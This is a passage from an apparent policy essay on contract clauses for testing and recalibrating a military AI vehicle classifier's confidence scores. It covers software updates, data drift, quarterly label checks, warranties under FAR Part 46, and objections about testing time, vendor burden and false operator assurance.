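These rules may soon change. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the September 2026 proposals include Part 12 and give no date for a final rule. Part 46 was not in that set or in the June set described in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). In *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), Wiley expected the remaining parts before the end of the year. The government is also considering renumbering all the standard clauses, so a contract should cite each one by number, title and date.

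### Updates, drift and new tests

> (j) Updates. Before operators use a new software version, the Contractor shall run it and the last tested version on a stored set of images from every cell. If no label changes and no score moves by more than 0.005, the earlier result stands. Otherwise, the Government may repeat the test in the affected cells.

This check takes little work because it compares two versions, so no one has to know what the images show. Comparing with the last tested version prevents small changes from adding up unnoticed. A retrained model will usually need a new test even if its training data are the same because, according to the Department of Defense manual on operational testing, repeated training on the same inputs can produce different models.

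Scores can also become wrong when the software hasn't changed, for example because the enemy adds decoys or the unit moves. The manual requires program managers to set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. It also requires test organizations to support timely detection of data drift (a change in the inputs) and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Drift detection can show that the images have changed without showing whether the scores are still right, so it is not enough on its own.

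In this example, the second aircraft's crew can supply the missing evidence by recording what each vehicle was. Suppose the unit checks 100 such labels per cell every quarter, with a mean confidence of 0.95, and raises an alarm if ten or more are wrong. If the scores are still calibrated, the alarm goes off in about 3 percent of checks, or about once every three years across the three cells. If accuracy has fallen to 0.85, it goes off in about 94 percent of checks. After an alarm, operators should resume checking the video in that cell until the government has tested it again.

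Other changes should trigger a new test without waiting for an alarm:

- operators start acting at a different score;
- new camera software changes the images;
- the unit moves to terrain or weather outside the schedule;
- the share of military trucks falls below 41 percent.

The contract also has to say who pays for a correction. If a defect appears after acceptance, and any warranty has expired and no other remedy exists, DoD contracting officers must ask the contractor to fix it for free but cannot compel the contractor to do so. A calibration warranty would give the government a firmer right to a correction. The factors Part 46 lists for deciding whether to use a warranty include how hard defects are to detect before acceptance and whether the government can track them, which the quarterly check would help it do. The head of the contracting office usually has to approve a warranty, except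 in cases such as commercial purchases.

The warranty should cover only the conditions and class mix in the schedule, since the contractor cannot control what the enemy does. To cover changes outside the schedule, the government can buy an option for recalibration at a price agreed in advance.

### The main objections

Testing takes time, and program offices are under orders to field AI quickly. In the example, the system labels about 30 percent of vehicles "military truck" with a score of at least 0.90, so the 1,800 detections require about 6,000 vehicle passes. At 300 passes a day, that takes 20 days, plus the time to prepare the labels for the test. But the government needs many of the same images anyway to test accuracy. It could also test cell A first, in about a week, and field the system for daytime use while the other tests continue.

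The objection is stronger against a long list of cells. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing, testers should make sure a viable test program can support each requirement, and a schedule of 60 cells may not meet that standard. The objection also holds when the need is urgent. A unit under attack may reasonably accept an untested classifier, but the system should then withhold its scores or mark them as unverified.

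Smaller vendors may also be reluctant to bid. A perfectly calibrated product fails this test about one time in ten, and a small company may be less able to survive a delayed payment and may have no military images for recalibration. The government can reduce these disadvantages by giving every bidder the same recalibration images and the scoring script, and by capping the charge for a retest, as paragraph (i) does. A published limit may help a new company compete with one that has a stronger reputation. Still, some commercial vendors will decline any sealed test that puts their payment at risk, and the program office has to decide whether it can do without them.

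The contract also fixes a measure while research on calibration is still developing. This matters less for the cell limits, because the difference between mean confidence and accuracy follows directly from the operator's decision. ECE is more likely to become outdated, which is one reason to use it only as a backstop. With complete score logs, the government can also apply a better measure to old tests. The problem is more serious for a detector that guides another sensor, or for fusion software that uses every class's probability, because there is less agreement on what to measure. In those cases, an early contract should require reports before it sets limits.

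The hardest objection to answer is that passing the test may give operators false assurance. An operator who hears that the scores "passed" may trust them in fog, or at a range that nobody tested. The acceptance certificate should therefore list the cells, class mix, software version and date, and the display should withhold scores when the system detects that it is outside those cells. The system can detect conditions such as range and time of day, but not a new kind of decoy on a clear day, so the display will show the same 0.95 as before until the follow-up flights reveal the errors.
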